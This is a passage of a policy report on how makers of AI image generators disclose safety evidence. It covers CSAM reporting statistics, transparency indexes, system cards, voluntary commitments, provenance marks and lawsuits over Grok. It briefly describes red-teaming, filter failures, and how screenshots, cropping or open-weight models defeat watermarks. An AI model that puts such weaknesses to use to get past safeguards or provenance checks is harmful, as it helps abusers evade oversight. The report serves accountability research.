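In August 2024, Google began allowing users to generate images of people again, starting with paying users. It used a new model and banned photorealistic images of identifiable individuals and any depictions of minors. Google said it had improved its evaluations and red teaming. The ban on identifiable people seems not to have lasted, since NewsGuard's analysts got a Google model to generate a picture of a real news presenter in late 2025.

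Google's later model cards barely reflect the episode. The cards for Gemini 3 Pro Image and Gemini 3.1 Flash Image list six kinds of forbidden content, but misrepresenting groups of people isn't among them, and neither card gives a rate for either error Raghavan described. OpenAI's 2025 addendum measured both bias and over-refusal. Google could have used similar scores to detect the refusals, but a bias score that simply rewards diversity would have rated Gemini's historical pictures highly.

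### Reports to the US clearinghouse

Companies in the United States must report any child sexual abuse material (CSAM) they become aware of to the CyberTipline, run by the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). NCMEC received 4,700 reports linked to generative AI in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024. In 2025 it received more than 1.5 million, out of 21.3 million reports of all kinds, according to NCMEC's *The work never stops*.

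Most of the increase came from Amazon AI Services, which submitted 1.1 million of the 1.5 million reports. None of its reports contained information that investigators could act on. Stanford CIS, a research centre on internet law, explains that Amazon had compared its training data with a database of known abuse images and reported the matches. These were existing pictures of real children. Amazon says it knows of no case in which its own models generated CSAM, according to Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*.

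Many of the matches may not have been CSAM. Amazon describes its scanning as "deliberately cautious", meaning it would rather flag too much than too little. Amazon reported 1,120,171 cases of suspected CSAM across its businesses in 2025 but only 26,500 of confirmed CSAM. In 2024 it made 64,195 reports in total. The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026) quotes the head of the CyberTipline, Fallon McNulty, who called Amazon "an outlier" and asked where the data had come from.

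The confusion began with the reporting form, which has a single checkbox for "Generative AI", according to Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data*. A company can tick it for an old photograph in a training set, a new AI-generated picture or a written request that produced nothing. Techdirt adds that nearly 80% of the AI-related reports in the first half of 2025 involved no AI-generated CSAM, yet for months the press treated the total number of reports as a measure of such material.

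NCMEC has since published a breakdown of the 2025 reports, part of which appears below.

| Kind of report | Number in 2025 | Did a generator make a new abuse image? |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's training data | 1.1 million | No |
| Other CSAM in training data | More than 12,000 | No |
| Users trying to generate CSAM with the help of an upload | More than 30,000 | Not necessarily |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM | More than 7,000 | Yes, but perhaps with another company's product |

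Only the last row necessarily involves AI-generated CSAM, and even there a user may have made the picture elsewhere and uploaded it. Excluding Amazon's reports leaves about 400,000 AI-related reports, and the other three rows account for only about 49,000 of them. Many of the 400,000 don't establish what part AI played, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026). The figure also counts reports, not separate victims or images.

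Reports to NCMEC rose about sixfold, from 67,000 to 400,000. The number of reports is roughly the number of incidents, multiplied by the share that companies detect and by the average number of reports per detected incident. A sixfold rise could therefore come from six times as many incidents, from twice as many incidents and three times the share detected, or from no change in abuse if a company began reporting every blocked prompt separately. NCMEC's totals don't show which of these happened, though abuse is unlikely to have stayed level while the use of AI grew so rapidly.

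OpenAI's figures also don't show how often its image generator produces CSAM. The company's reports to NCMEC rose sharply in 2025, according to the press article *OpenAI’s child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) explains that the company reports both uploads and requests. For example, some users upload existing abuse images and ask ChatGPT to describe them in detail. A report about such an upload concerns a serious crime, but it isn't evidence that ChatGPT's image generator can produce CSAM. If OpenAI blocked the request, the report shows that a safeguard worked.

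To test the claims in a system card, a reader would need separate counts of reports about uploads, requests that the system refused, and pictures that it made. Only pictures that the system made count as failures of the generator's safeguards. When companies publish only a single total, one that searches hard for abuse can look worse than one that hardly looks.

Oregon cites reports from xAI and X Corp. as evidence against Grok. These reports rose from 116,850 in December 2025 to 220,234 in January 2026. The timing fits the wave of edits, but X also reports users who post real photographs of abuse, and its moderators may have searched harder because of the scandal. The increase of about 103,000 is therefore not a count of pictures that Grok made.

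The share of reports that investigators can use would be a better measure of a company's enforcement than the total number. According to Oregon, which cites data given to Congress, xAI has submitted more than 135,000 reports since the beginning of 2025, and fewer than one in ten initially contained enough information for investigators to act on. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* advises developers to include details such as IP addresses and device identifiers in their reports so that police can find the suspect.

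### Images found by the Internet Watch Foundation

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds CSAM online and gets it removed, counts the AI-generated pictures themselves, which avoids confusing uploads, requests and output. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the IWF found 6,310 AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. The 40% increase compares six months with twelve, and the IWF found about 2.8 times as many images per month. Girls appeared in 98% of the pictures for which it recorded age and sex, and some pictures showed children under two.

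This is stronger evidence than NCMEC's total that more AI-generated CSAM is circulating, but the number depends on where the analysts look. One large collection on a single website can add thousands of pictures, and analysts may never see material that abusers share privately. The IWF's total is far smaller than the estimate for Grok, partly because CCDH extrapolated from a sample and counted the broader category of sexualised images.

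IWF's *Hundreds of kids say their images have been turned into AI-abuse* describes reports from British under-18s about sexual images of themselves that they say were faked or manipulated. These reports show harm to particular children, which a failure rate can't, but they come only from those who discovered the images and asked for help.

A picture on a website rarely comes with a record of how it was made. It could come from a hosted product whose filters failed or from an open-weight model. Unless the provenance marking survives, or police find the account or computer that produced the picture, nobody can blame a particular developer for a rise in the IWF's count.

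## Audits of the disclosures, and what is missing from them

Some researchers grade AI companies' disclosures rather than test their models. Three of these audits cover image generators: a transparency index from Stanford, a set of grades for training-data summaries, and an index of the openness of models described as open. They are good at finding gaps in the public record, but a developer can get a high grade from any of them and still sell a dangerous product.

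### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Since 2023, the *Foundation Model Transparency Index* has graded companies that build large general-purpose models. The latest edition (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions, each worth one point. The questions include whether a company discloses the sources of its training data, and whether it tests for risks before release and publishes the results.

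Seven companies wrote their own reports, and the team compiled reports on the other six from public documents. Two team members scored each answer separately. They agreed 89.4% of the time and settled their disagreements by discussion. All 13 companies could then respond to their scores, which rose by 9.7 points on average as a result.

Midjourney V7 is the only image generator in the index. The team graded the other companies on models that produce text, such as OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 3, so OpenAI's score of 35 doesn't cover its image system cards. Microsoft and Adobe declined to take part. Stability AI, which scored well above average in 2023, didn't reply. One company that declined said it didn't see itself as an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy.

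| | Midjourney | xAI | OpenAI | Google | Average of all 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total score out of 100 | 14 | 14 | 35 | 41 | 41 |
| Acquiring training data | 0% | 0% | 8% | 33% | 31% |
| Risks | 0% | 0% | 60% | 20% | 32% |
| Safeguards in the model | 0% | 0% | 80% | 40% | 37% |
| Release | 63% | 50% | 63% | 88% | 69% |
| Monitoring after release | 0% | 0% | 71% | 43% | 43% |
| Rules for users | 60% | 60% | 60% | 80% | 69% |

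Midjourney and xAI shared last place. Midjourney earned most of its 14 points for things that nearly every company publishes, such as terms of use, a change log and a list of forbidden uses. It earned none for disclosing which risks it had considered, how it had tested for them or whether its safeguards worked. It was also the only company that published no evaluation of its model's abilities.

xAI got the same zeros for risks, safeguards and monitoring, in the month when Grok's image editor became available to all users of X. The score reflected how little xAI had published about safety. But Midjourney had the same score, so the index couldn't have told anyone which of the two was about to have a scandal.

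A low score can also mean that a company made little effort to take part. Companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high as the others, partly because they could reveal unpublished information. To separate effort from openness, Wan and colleagues looked at six questions that depend on information any outsider could find, such as published terms of use. Companies that wrote their own reports were still more open, averaging 4.6 points on these questions compared with 3.5 for the others, but the gap was much smaller than in the total scores.

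The team may also have missed some public information about the other six companies. It also searched with an AI agent, which found relevant material that people had overlooked for an average of 13 questions per company, while people found material that the agent had missed for an average of 8 questions per company.

The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. That drop overstates the decline in transparency, because only nine questions stayed the same and the team graded a different group of companies. But some companies did become more secretive. In 2024, OpenAI disclosed that it enforced its usage rules with warnings, suspensions and bans. Wan and colleagues found that it disclosed much less about enforcement for o3. Its account included a statement that the model can refuse to call the image generation tool.

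### Credit for publishing bad results

One objection to such an index is that it rewards companies for publishing rather than for being safe. A developer gets the point for disclosing its risk tests whether the results are good or bad. IBM, which came first with 95 points, reported safety scores between 0.81 and 0.87 for seven kinds of harm, but would have earned the same point with scores of 0.2. A company can sometimes earn a point by disclosing that it doesn't have the information and naming the supplier that does. Each question also counts equally, so disclosing a data centre's water use is worth as much as disclosing a risk test.

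Wan and colleagues describe transparency as an "instrumental good", meaning that it is valuable because it helps achieve other goals. They measure how companies behave and leave the safety of models to other tests. According to the project's official page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the team also made points harder to earn to make sure disclosures are useful. A developer could previously earn a point by describing its model as capable of "text generation", but now has to list the abilities it specifically trained for.

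This is a fair defence of the index, but it also means that the total is not a safety ranking. The answers to individual questions are more informative. Only three of the 13 companies published tests of how well their models' safeguards worked, and none published the code and prompts an outsider would need to repeat those tests.

Some evidence also suggests that grading companies makes them publish more. An earlier study found that, of 16 companies that had promised the US government to protect their model files from theft, 11 had published nothing about how they did so by the end of 2024. In the 2025 index, eight of 13 companies disclosed such measures, and Wan and colleagues say that some did so because of the index.

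### Grading Microsoft's training-data summary

EU law requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group at Trinity College Dublin, grades these summaries. AIAL's *MAI-Image-2* (2026) gave Microsoft's summary for the image generator of the same name 70.12% (a C+) for transparency and 46.2% (a D+) for usefulness. Transparency covers whether the answers are clear, complete, consistent and correct, and usefulness covers whether people can access and understand the information.

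Microsoft did best on its private data sources, with 89% for transparency and 100% for usefulness. It did much worse on public datasets, with 30% and 44%. It scored only 17% for completeness in the section on data processing, where a developer describes how it removed illegal content.

Microsoft's *Data Summary for MAI-Image-2.5* (2026) is an incomplete account of the model's training data. Microsoft trained the model on more than a billion images and gave "special attention" to pictures of people, including portraits and full-body shots. It acknowledges that its web crawl leans heavily towards a few large social platforms and image hosts, but doesn't name them. A woman who posts photographs of herself online therefore can't tell whether Microsoft used them.

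Microsoft refers readers to a later section for how it filtered this material, but wrote only one sentence there, stating that it follows the law and best practice to avoid or remove illegal content. Elsewhere in the summary, Microsoft mentions safety classifiers and Bing's safety filters, but doesn't say whether it compared the images with databases of known CSAM or how many matches it found.

Part of the problem is the official form, on which developers only have to list private datasets from third parties "if publicly known". Microsoft answered that its deals are confidential. If it gave a similar answer for MAI-Image-2, it got its best grades in a section that identified none of these suppliers. AIAL can check whether a company filled in the form properly, but a good grade doesn't make up for information the form doesn't require.

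### An openness index and FLUX.2

The European Open Source AI Index's *FLUX* (2026) is a checklist for the open-weight model FLUX.2 [dev]. The index found no list of data sources, no training code, no information about hardware and no research paper. It also records the registration requirement and notes that the licence doesn't meet the usual standard for open-source software.

Someone who read only this entry would think that Black Forest Labs had disclosed very little. It records that the model card covers risks, but not how much the card discloses about the company's safety tests and its decision to release the model. Openness can also conflict with safety, as when requiring registration makes a model less open but gives the company some idea of who has the files.

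### What OpenAI's cards gained and lost

OpenAI has published more about its image generators than its main competitors have, but it hasn't simply added information with each new card.

| Information | GPT-4o images (March 2025) | Images 2.0 (April 2026) | Images 2.5 (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-refusal | Yes | No | No |
| Bias | Yes | No | No |
| Outside red teaming | Yes | No | No |
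| Number of test cases | For some risk areas | Overall | No |
| How the grader reached a verdict | No | Consensus of ten judgements | No |
| Separate results for prompt and image checks | No | Yes | No |
| Failure rates by category | Some risk areas | No | Nine categories |
| Significance tests | No | No | Yes |
| Biological risk of the pictures | No | Expert review | Adapted text tests |

The additions are valuable. In the card for Images 2.5, OpenAI also warned that its automated labels may contain errors. But it left out several details from the previous card.

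Some of the information that disappeared after 2025 would also be useful today. The GPT-4o addendum included a test of whether the model added unrealistic diversity to pictures of groups such as "the founding fathers", the kind of error that embarrassed Google in 2024. People in GPT-4o's pictures had the expected characteristics 97% of the time, compared with 92% for DALL·E 3. OpenAI considered this test "saturated", meaning that models already did too well for it to show much further progress, which is a reasonable argument for dropping it.

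The same argument doesn't work for gender, because most of the individuals GPT-4o drew were still male. OpenAI wrote that it would use two measures of gender diversity as "key metrics" for its future progress. Neither measure appears in the cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5, so outsiders can't tell whether it has made any.

Images 1.5, released in December 2025, seems to have had no system card. OpenAI's *The new ChatGPT Images is here* (2025), the launch post, contains no safety results and doesn't mention a card. The later Images 2.0 card links to this post for Images 1.5, but to the addendum for the GPT-4o generator. OpenAI probably tested Images 1.5, since the post credits 22 people for work on safety, policy and related areas. But it published no results, though it advertised the model as better at keeping a person's appearance consistent and at producing "more believable clothing and hairstyle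 try-ons". Those abilities also make it easier to produce a convincing sexual fake from an ordinary photograph.

OpenAI resumed publishing cards in 2026 and released one for Images 2.6 in November. In its list of safety documents, OpenAI describes this card as covering the model's capabilities, safety evaluations, safeguards and image provenance. The description doesn't mention bias, over-refusal or outside testers.

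### The missing evidence

The most important missing figure is how often forbidden images reach users in practice. OpenAI came closest to publishing this in 2022, with its figures on flagged DALL·E 2 images. Its cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 contain no such rate.

OpenAI could estimate the share of images that break its rules by having people review a random sample. If they found no forbidden images among 300,000, OpenAI could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about one in 100,000. That would still allow up to 40,000 forbidden images among the 4 billion that people make with its tools each week. Reviewers would find more violations for the same effort if they looked mainly at images that the filters had scored as borderline, but OpenAI would then need to correct for this when calculating the overall rate.

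Developers also keep most of their test prompts and judging rules secret. For example, OpenAI hasn't published the instructions it gave its grader for Images 2.0. Without these details, nobody can fully explain why OpenAI and outside researchers get such different results for hateful images.

Seven of the 13 companies in the Stanford index disclosed thresholds for unacceptable risk, but Midjourney and xAI did not. For their image generators, OpenAI and Google disclose such thresholds only for severe dangers, not for sexual images of real people. Neither company names the people who apply the thresholds.

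None of the cards from OpenAI, Google or Microsoft gives full red-team findings, which would include how many attacks the testers tried, how many worked, what the company fixed and which attacks still worked at launch.

Results by language are also missing, although Chu and colleagues found that the language of a request can make a large difference. Tests in other languages would be especially useful for a model like Microsoft's MAI-Image-2.5, which was trained on English text only, because a filter built for English may miss forbidden requests in another language.

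OpenAI could easily have published separate results for image editing in 2025, because it ran its synthetic conversations for GPT-4o both with and without uploaded images, but it combined the results. The card for Images 2.5 has no separate line for edits.

The disclosures also don't give separate results for sexual images of real people. OpenAI based its 2025 results for erotic content on 364 examples from human testers and 927 synthetic ones, but didn't disclose how many involved a real person. To report these separately, OpenAI would only need to count those examples and the failures among them.

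Outsiders can't inspect the training data of OpenAI's, Google's or Microsoft's image generators the way Thiel inspected LAION-5B. OpenAI writes that it uses safety classifiers to "prevent or reduce" harmful material in its data, but it gives no figure for how much the classifiers removed or missed.

No independent group has repeated a developer's own safety test of an image generator and published the result. Repeating a test would require the developer's prompts and grader, and the same version of the filters. Outside tests with new prompts are valuable, but they can't show whether the developer's original figure was right.

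Finally, readers usually can't follow what happens to the safeguards after launch. Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content* describes a web page that is supposed to provide continuing updates on OpenAI's models, whereas system cards cover only the situation at launch. But the measures Engadget mentions, such as hallucination rates and resistance to jailbreaks, are for chatbots. A dated list of changes to the filters and policies around Images 2.0 might have explained why OpenAI published two different failure rates for it.

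Developers also publish some documents too late for people who must decide at launch whether to use a product. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Google was significantly late in publishing a model card for Gemini 2.5, a text model.

### Which reasons for withholding hold up

Companies gave Wan and colleagues several reasons for not answering questions about their text models. Anthropic responded to 27 of the 100 questions with the same statement about protecting its competitive advantage and intellectual property. Google withheld information on 30 and often gave more specific reasons, such as trade secrets, the lack of standard methods, and the risk that attackers could tamper with known data sources. For image generators, the strength of these reasons depends on what the company would have to reveal.

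| Missing evidence | Best reason to withhold it | What the company could do |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden images in real use | Lawsuits and bad publicity | Publish the rate and how it was measured |
| Test prompts and judging rules | Working prompts help abusers | Publish the rules and some harmless examples; give an auditor the rest |
| Thresholds and who applied them | Legal exposure; harassment of staff | Publish thresholds and job titles; give a regulator the names |
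| Full red-team findings | Unfixed attacks help abusers | Publish the numbers; give an auditor the methods |
| Results by language and for editing | They show abusers where filters are weak | Tell a regulator at once; publish after a fix |
| Sexual images of real people | Lawsuits by victims | Publish the rate and sample size |
| Training data | Copyright suits, trade secrets, links to abuse images | Let an authorised auditor inspect it |
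| Outside replication | Confidential prompts and tools | Give independent testers controlled access |
| Changes after launch | Exact settings help abusers | Publish a dated, general description |

Publishing prompts that still work, or links to abusive images in training data, could help abusers. That risk is a poor reason to keep an overall failure rate secret, because the rate doesn't show anyone how to make a forbidden image. General descriptions are usually safe to publish too. Google and Anthropic both cite security as a reason for withholding other information, yet both disclosed enough about how they protect their model files to earn the point for it in the Stanford index. Wan and colleagues argue that disclosing this level of detail reduces security little or not at all.

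Disclosing almost anything in the table exposes a company to legal risk. If a company publishes a high failure rate for sexual deepfakes, a victim's lawyer can quote it in court. Wan and colleagues expect this to discourage companies from reporting risks, and think that copyright suits discourage them from disclosing training data. Sharing results privately with a regulator solves only part of the problem, since the regulator may be able to fine the company. Sharing them with an independent auditor who has a duty of confidentiality is less risky, but this may only delay the problem, because a court may still order the company to hand over its test results. The public also has little reason to accept legal risk as a justification for secrecy, because that argument is strongest for the companies with the worst results.

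Trade secrets are a good reason not to publish details of training data or a model's design, though not an absolute one, since IBM earned every point for disclosing its data, computing power and costs. IBM probably gains more from openness than Midjourney would, because it sells mainly to businesses, which may want such assurances. An auditor could inspect Microsoft's confidential data deals without publishing them, as long as the auditor, not Microsoft, chose which files to examine.

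Google's point about the lack of standard methods applies to image generators too. Two companies may both report a 1% failure rate while counting different pictures as failures. A company can address this by publishing its definition of a failure with the result, as OpenAI partly did for Images 2.0.

Companies have the weakest case for withholding two of the most useful figures: the rate of forbidden images in real use and the rate at which safeguards fail to block sexual images of real people. A company could publish both without revealing a working prompt, a user's picture or anything about how it trained the model.

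## Voluntary commitments

No law required OpenAI to publish failure rates for its image generators, but it had promised in 2023 to report safety tests of its major models. OpenAI and other developers have made three sets of public commitments relevant to image generators. The White House announced two, in 2023 and 2024, and the third is Safety by Design, the child-safety principles from Thorn and All Tech Is Human.

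| Developer | White House 2023 | White House 2024 | Safety by Design | Progress reported through Thorn in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Survey answers |
| Google | Yes | No | Yes | Survey answers and its own report |
| Meta | Yes | No | Yes | Survey answers |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | Link to its own report |
| Amazon | Yes | No | Yes | Link to its own report |
| Stability AI | Yes | No | Yes | Link to its own report |
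| Adobe | Yes | Yes | No | None |
| Black Forest Labs, Midjourney, Runway, xAI | No | No | No | None |

### The 2023 promise to publish test results

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, made the eight commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The sixth commitment is to publish a report on every significant new model within scope. The report should cover safety evaluations, effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial tests used to judge whether the model was fit for release.

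Recent documents on image generators don't meet this description. Google's image cards contain no adversarial test results, Microsoft's latest card has no safety figures, and OpenAI's cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 don't cover bias.

The scope of the promise is unclear, so it is hard to say whether the companies have broken it. The July text covers models more powerful than "the current industry frontier" and gives DALL·E 2 as the example for images. If "current" means July 2023, the promise covers almost every image generator that these companies have released since. If it means the date of each release, a company could leave out any model that isn't more powerful than all its competitors.

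The September version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), covers only models more powerful than the company's own best model. It also drops the reference to DALL·E 2, so it isn't clear whether a company should compare a new image generator with its other image generators or with its best language model.

The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the commitments weren't undone when the government rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI. They therefore still seem to apply, at least in the United States. The commitments don't specify which country's regulations would end them, so a company could argue that EU law has already replaced part of its promise.

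The White House didn't set up a system to monitor the commitments. Wang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no criteria and looked for public evidence, up to the end of 2024, that the companies met them. The 16 companies met 53% of the criteria on average. OpenAI had the highest score, 83%. Google scored 77%, Microsoft 73%, Adobe and Stability AI 37% each, and Apple 13%.

These scores provide little information about image generators, because the questions about particular models concerned each company's flagship model. The wording of the commitments also made scoring difficult, and the two scorers initially disagreed on almost a quarter of the answers. For example, Meta earned the point for taking steps to "protect children" because it works with child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

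### The 2024 promises on sexual images

The second set of promises dealt directly with sexual images. According to the White House (2024), Adobe, Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft and OpenAI promised to test repeatedly whether their models could produce image-based sexual abuse. They also promised to keep such abuse out of their training data, as did Common Crawl, which collects web pages that many developers train on.

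The five AI companies also promised to remove nude images from training data, but only "when appropriate and depending on the purpose of the model". This leaves the decision to the developer. Some exceptions are legitimate, such as medical images, but an outsider can't show that a company broke the promise without knowing what it considered appropriate. OpenAI had removed the most explicit sexual images from DALL·E 3's training data a year earlier, so the promise may not have changed much at OpenAI.

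The announcement has no end date, so these promises are presumably still in effect. It also includes no commitment to publish results, so a company could keep all three promises without telling anyone how often its image generator produces a fake nude of a real person.

### Safety by Design progress reports

The Safety by Design principles include a promise to report progress. *All Tech Is Human Partners with Thorn and Leading Tech Companies* (Polgar, 2024) lists the ten companies that signed at the launch in April 2024. Invoke, which sells image-generation software, joined in July. The companies' other commitments include removing child sexual abuse material from training data, testing their models within the limits of the law, and developing ways to mark or detect AI-generated images.

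*Safety by Design* (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025), published for Thorn, presents the first annual review. All 11 companies reported in some form. Amazon, Microsoft and Stability AI only linked to their own reports, while the other eight answered a survey. Thorn didn't audit any of the information.

OpenAI answered the question about training data in one sentence, saying that it takes steps to remove CSAM and other harmful content and reduces its processing of personal data. Google gave more detail. It had written more than 19,000 adversarial prompts about child safety and used them to evaluate over 700,000 responses in 2024. Google didn't reveal how many of those responses failed, so the total indicates how much testing it did but not how safe its model is. It also disclosed finding CSAM in 2025 in data it was preparing for training, and reporting it to NCMEC, but didn't reveal how much it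 found.

Companies that answered the survey could also let Thorn list the gaps between their promises and their actions. In the review's section on model development, only the entries for Civitai, Invoke, Metaphysic and Mistral AI include such a list. Thorn found, for example, that Metaphysic, which makes AI video for film studios, hadn't yet begun consistent red teaming for child abuse material. The entries for OpenAI, Google and Meta have no list, which could make the smaller companies look worse by comparison.

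Mistral AI, a French developer, signed the principles, but they don't fully cover its product. The company relies on Black Forest Labs, which isn't a signatory, for image generation. The promise to test applies to a company's own models, and Thorn found no gap in Mistral AI's testing. Black Forest Labs tested its FLUX.2 models for CSAM, but another supplier might not.

According to *Safety by Design Three-Month Progress Report* (Portnoff, 2025), Thorn recommended that every company report quarterly, but only Civitai, Invoke and Metaphysic agreed. In October 2024, Civitai and Metaphysic reported no further progress since July, and Metaphysic explained that it was busy raising money.

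Thorn (2025) has since moved to annual reports from companies "who choose to participate". Its page of progress reports lists no second annual review, which would have been due around October 2026 on the same timetable. Signatories have published other child-safety information in 2026, such as OpenAI's model card for its CSAM classifier, but it doesn't cover whether they kept these promises. Runway, which never signed, published its own account in May 2026. McDowell reported that the company sent 516 reports to NCMEC in 2025.

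### Provenance marking

In 2023, the companies agreed to mark realistic AI-generated images and to provide tools for recognising images made by their own generators. Outsiders can check this promise much more easily than the others made that year, because anyone with access to an image generator and a checking tool can test whether a new image carries a mark.

Developers mainly use two kinds of mark. With C2PA, the generator attaches a cryptographically signed record of where the file came from, which can include the tool and the date. Software can check who signed the record and whether anyone has altered the file since. With SynthID, the generator adds an invisible signal to the pixels, which software can detect.

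| | C2PA metadata | SynthID watermark |
|---|---|---|
| What a valid mark shows | A known issuer, such as OpenAI, signed the file | A tool that uses SynthID generated or processed the image |
| Extra information | Can include the tool, date and editing history | Very little |
| How the mark is lost | Screenshots, resizing, format changes, some uploads, deliberate removal | Enough compression, cropping, noise or editing |

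OpenAI began adding C2PA metadata to DALL·E 3 images in 2024. In May 2026, it added SynthID watermarks to images from ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its API, according to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). The two marks complement each other because the watermark may survive a screenshot that destroys the metadata.

OpenAI also released a preview of a public checking tool that month, almost three years after promising to develop such tools. Wang and colleagues had already given OpenAI full marks for provenance, based on evidence from 2024, when the company had offered only a research preview of an image detector. Google added a SynthID check to its Gemini app in November 2025. *Nano Banana 2* (Raisinghani, 2026) reports that people had used the check more than 20 million times by February. This figure shows demand for such tools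 but does not measure their accuracy.

A user could test OpenAI's promise by making an image in ChatGPT and uploading the original file to the checker, followed by a screenshot or cropped copy. If the checker found nothing in the original file, OpenAI would need to explain why, although it warns that coverage varies by product, file type and export method.

A positive result is fairly strong evidence that an image passed through OpenAI's tools, but it doesn't prove that the scene is fake. OpenAI says the checker looks for signs that its tools "processed" a file, so a real photograph that someone brightened in ChatGPT could test positive. A politician might run an embarrassing photograph of themselves through ChatGPT and present the positive result as evidence of a forgery. The checker also doesn't identify the person who made an image, so the victim of a sexual deepfake can't use it to find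 out whom to report.

A negative result is much weaker evidence, and its strength depends on how often the marks survive. Suppose 200 of 1,000 suspicious images came from OpenAI. If 90% of those kept a detectable mark, 820 images would have no OpenAI mark, and 20 of them, or about 2%, would be OpenAI's. If only half kept it, 900 images would have no OpenAI mark, and 100 of them, or about 11%, would be OpenAI's. OpenAI's announcement doesn't include a survival rate. Even if OpenAI didn't make an image, another company's generator may have.

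Provenance marking is least effective against the people most likely to cause harm. Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025) describes simple metadata as too easy to strip and reports that almost no open-source releases include provenance marking. Someone who runs an open-weight model at home can usually switch the marking off. The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google’s SynthID* points out that OpenAI's measures do nothing about images from less scrupulous companies. In the EU, marking is also becoming a legal duty rather than a purely voluntary commitment.

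### How a promise can become enforceable

None of the three sets of promises has its own penalty for breaking it. But a company can break the law by falsely claiming to have a safeguard, even if the law doesn't require that safeguard. Consumer-protection laws commonly prohibit businesses from misleading customers, and the best-documented attempts to hold the maker of an image generator to its public statements rely on these laws.

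The City of Baltimore used X's and xAI's published rules against them in its lawsuit over Grok. X told users that it prohibited non-consensual sexual content, and xAI's policies forbade sexualised depictions of real people. Baltimore calls these rules "deceptive misrepresentations" because Grok was producing the forbidden images. The city also objects to the marketing of Grok as a safe assistant for everyday people, as Insurance Journal (2026) reported.

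Virginia's suit also targets X's January announcement of new limits on editing pictures of real people. The state calls X's statements "false, deceptive or misleading", according to *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026). Virginia wants the companies to pay penalties and give up any profits from the alleged violations.

The companies can plausibly answer part of these claims by arguing that a rule such as "users may not make sexual images of real people" is an instruction to customers, not necessarily a promise that the product will stop them. That argument is weaker for the January announcement, because X was describing what its own system would do.

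If the states win, other developers may respond by promising less. OpenAI's statement that it has "protections in place to help prevent" sexual deepfakes would be hard to prove false, whereas a single counterexample would disprove "our system blocks all sexual deepfakes." Publishing an accurate failure rate is also fairly safe under these laws, since it tells customers that the product sometimes fails. Saying nothing may still expose a company to legal claims, because Baltimore also accuses the companies of failing to disclose important facts about Grok's risks.

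Contracts can make promises binding without a regulator. A business that buys image generation for its own app could require the developer to guarantee a safeguard, then sue if the guarantee was false. Metaphysic instead requires film studios to guarantee by contract that the data they supply contains nothing illegal. OpenAI applies its rules to developers who build on its models and says it bans those who fail to fix persistent abuse by their users. An app store can also remove an app that breaks its rules, but the store decides when to act, and Apple and Google, which both run app stores, have their own image generators.

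Securities regulators or investors may also be able to sue a company for fraud if it tells shareholders that its filters work while knowing that they don't. They would generally have to show that the false statement mattered to investors, which is easier after a scandal has cost the company money. Such lawsuits protect shareholders rather than the people in the pictures, but the risk of being sued gives executives a reason to check what their safety teams publish.

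### Whether voluntary disclosure is worth having

The main advantage of voluntary disclosure is that companies can start before lawmakers agree on what to require. OpenAI voluntarily published failure rates in nine categories, which a legal form written a few years earlier might not have included. Wang and colleagues add that companies can try different approaches and pursue goals other than minimizing legal risk.

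Companies sometimes also voluntarily disclose weaknesses in their safety tools. OpenAI reported that its CSAM classifier performed poorly on images of Black children, and Metaphysic acknowledged that its age-estimation tools worked less well than its tools for detecting sexual content.

The drawback is that the developer also chooses what to measure. Civitai reported detecting more than 252,000 forbidden prompts by January 2025, but readers can't tell how many it missed. Thorn cites blocked attempts and other self-reported figures as evidence that Safety by Design is effective when companies apply it rigorously. These figures show that the companies acted, but nobody can judge how well their measures worked without knowing what got through.

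A developer can also stop publishing a figure once it becomes embarrassing, or never sign a commitment. xAI didn't join any of the three schemes, and its image generator caused the largest documented scandal. Careful companies are probably more willing to sign, so voluntary schemes are least likely to include the companies that most need outside pressure. For the same reason, xAI's example doesn't prove that signing makes companies safer.

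Better-written promises would fix some of this. Wang and colleagues recommend stating exactly what a company must do and what evidence would prove it has done so. They also suggest a public progress report after six months. Thorn has helped draft a child-safety standard at the IEEE, an engineering body. The standard's working group voted in September 2025 to put the draft to a ballot. Thorn hopes that such standards will make outside audits possible, which its own progress reports lack.

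## What the law requires

In 2023, companies promised to mark AI-made images, and the EU, California, China and South Korea have since made this a legal requirement. Other laws require developers to publish information, report to an authority, remove images or keep a tool off the market. Only the requirement to publish gives the public something to read, and none of the laws below requires developers to publish how often their image generators produce forbidden images.

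| Duty | Law | Who must comply | Applies from | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish | EU AI Act, Article 53(1)(d): training-data summary | Providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| Publish | California AB 2013, Civil Code § 3110–3111: training-data summary | Anyone offering a generative AI system to Californians | 1 January 2026 | None of its own |
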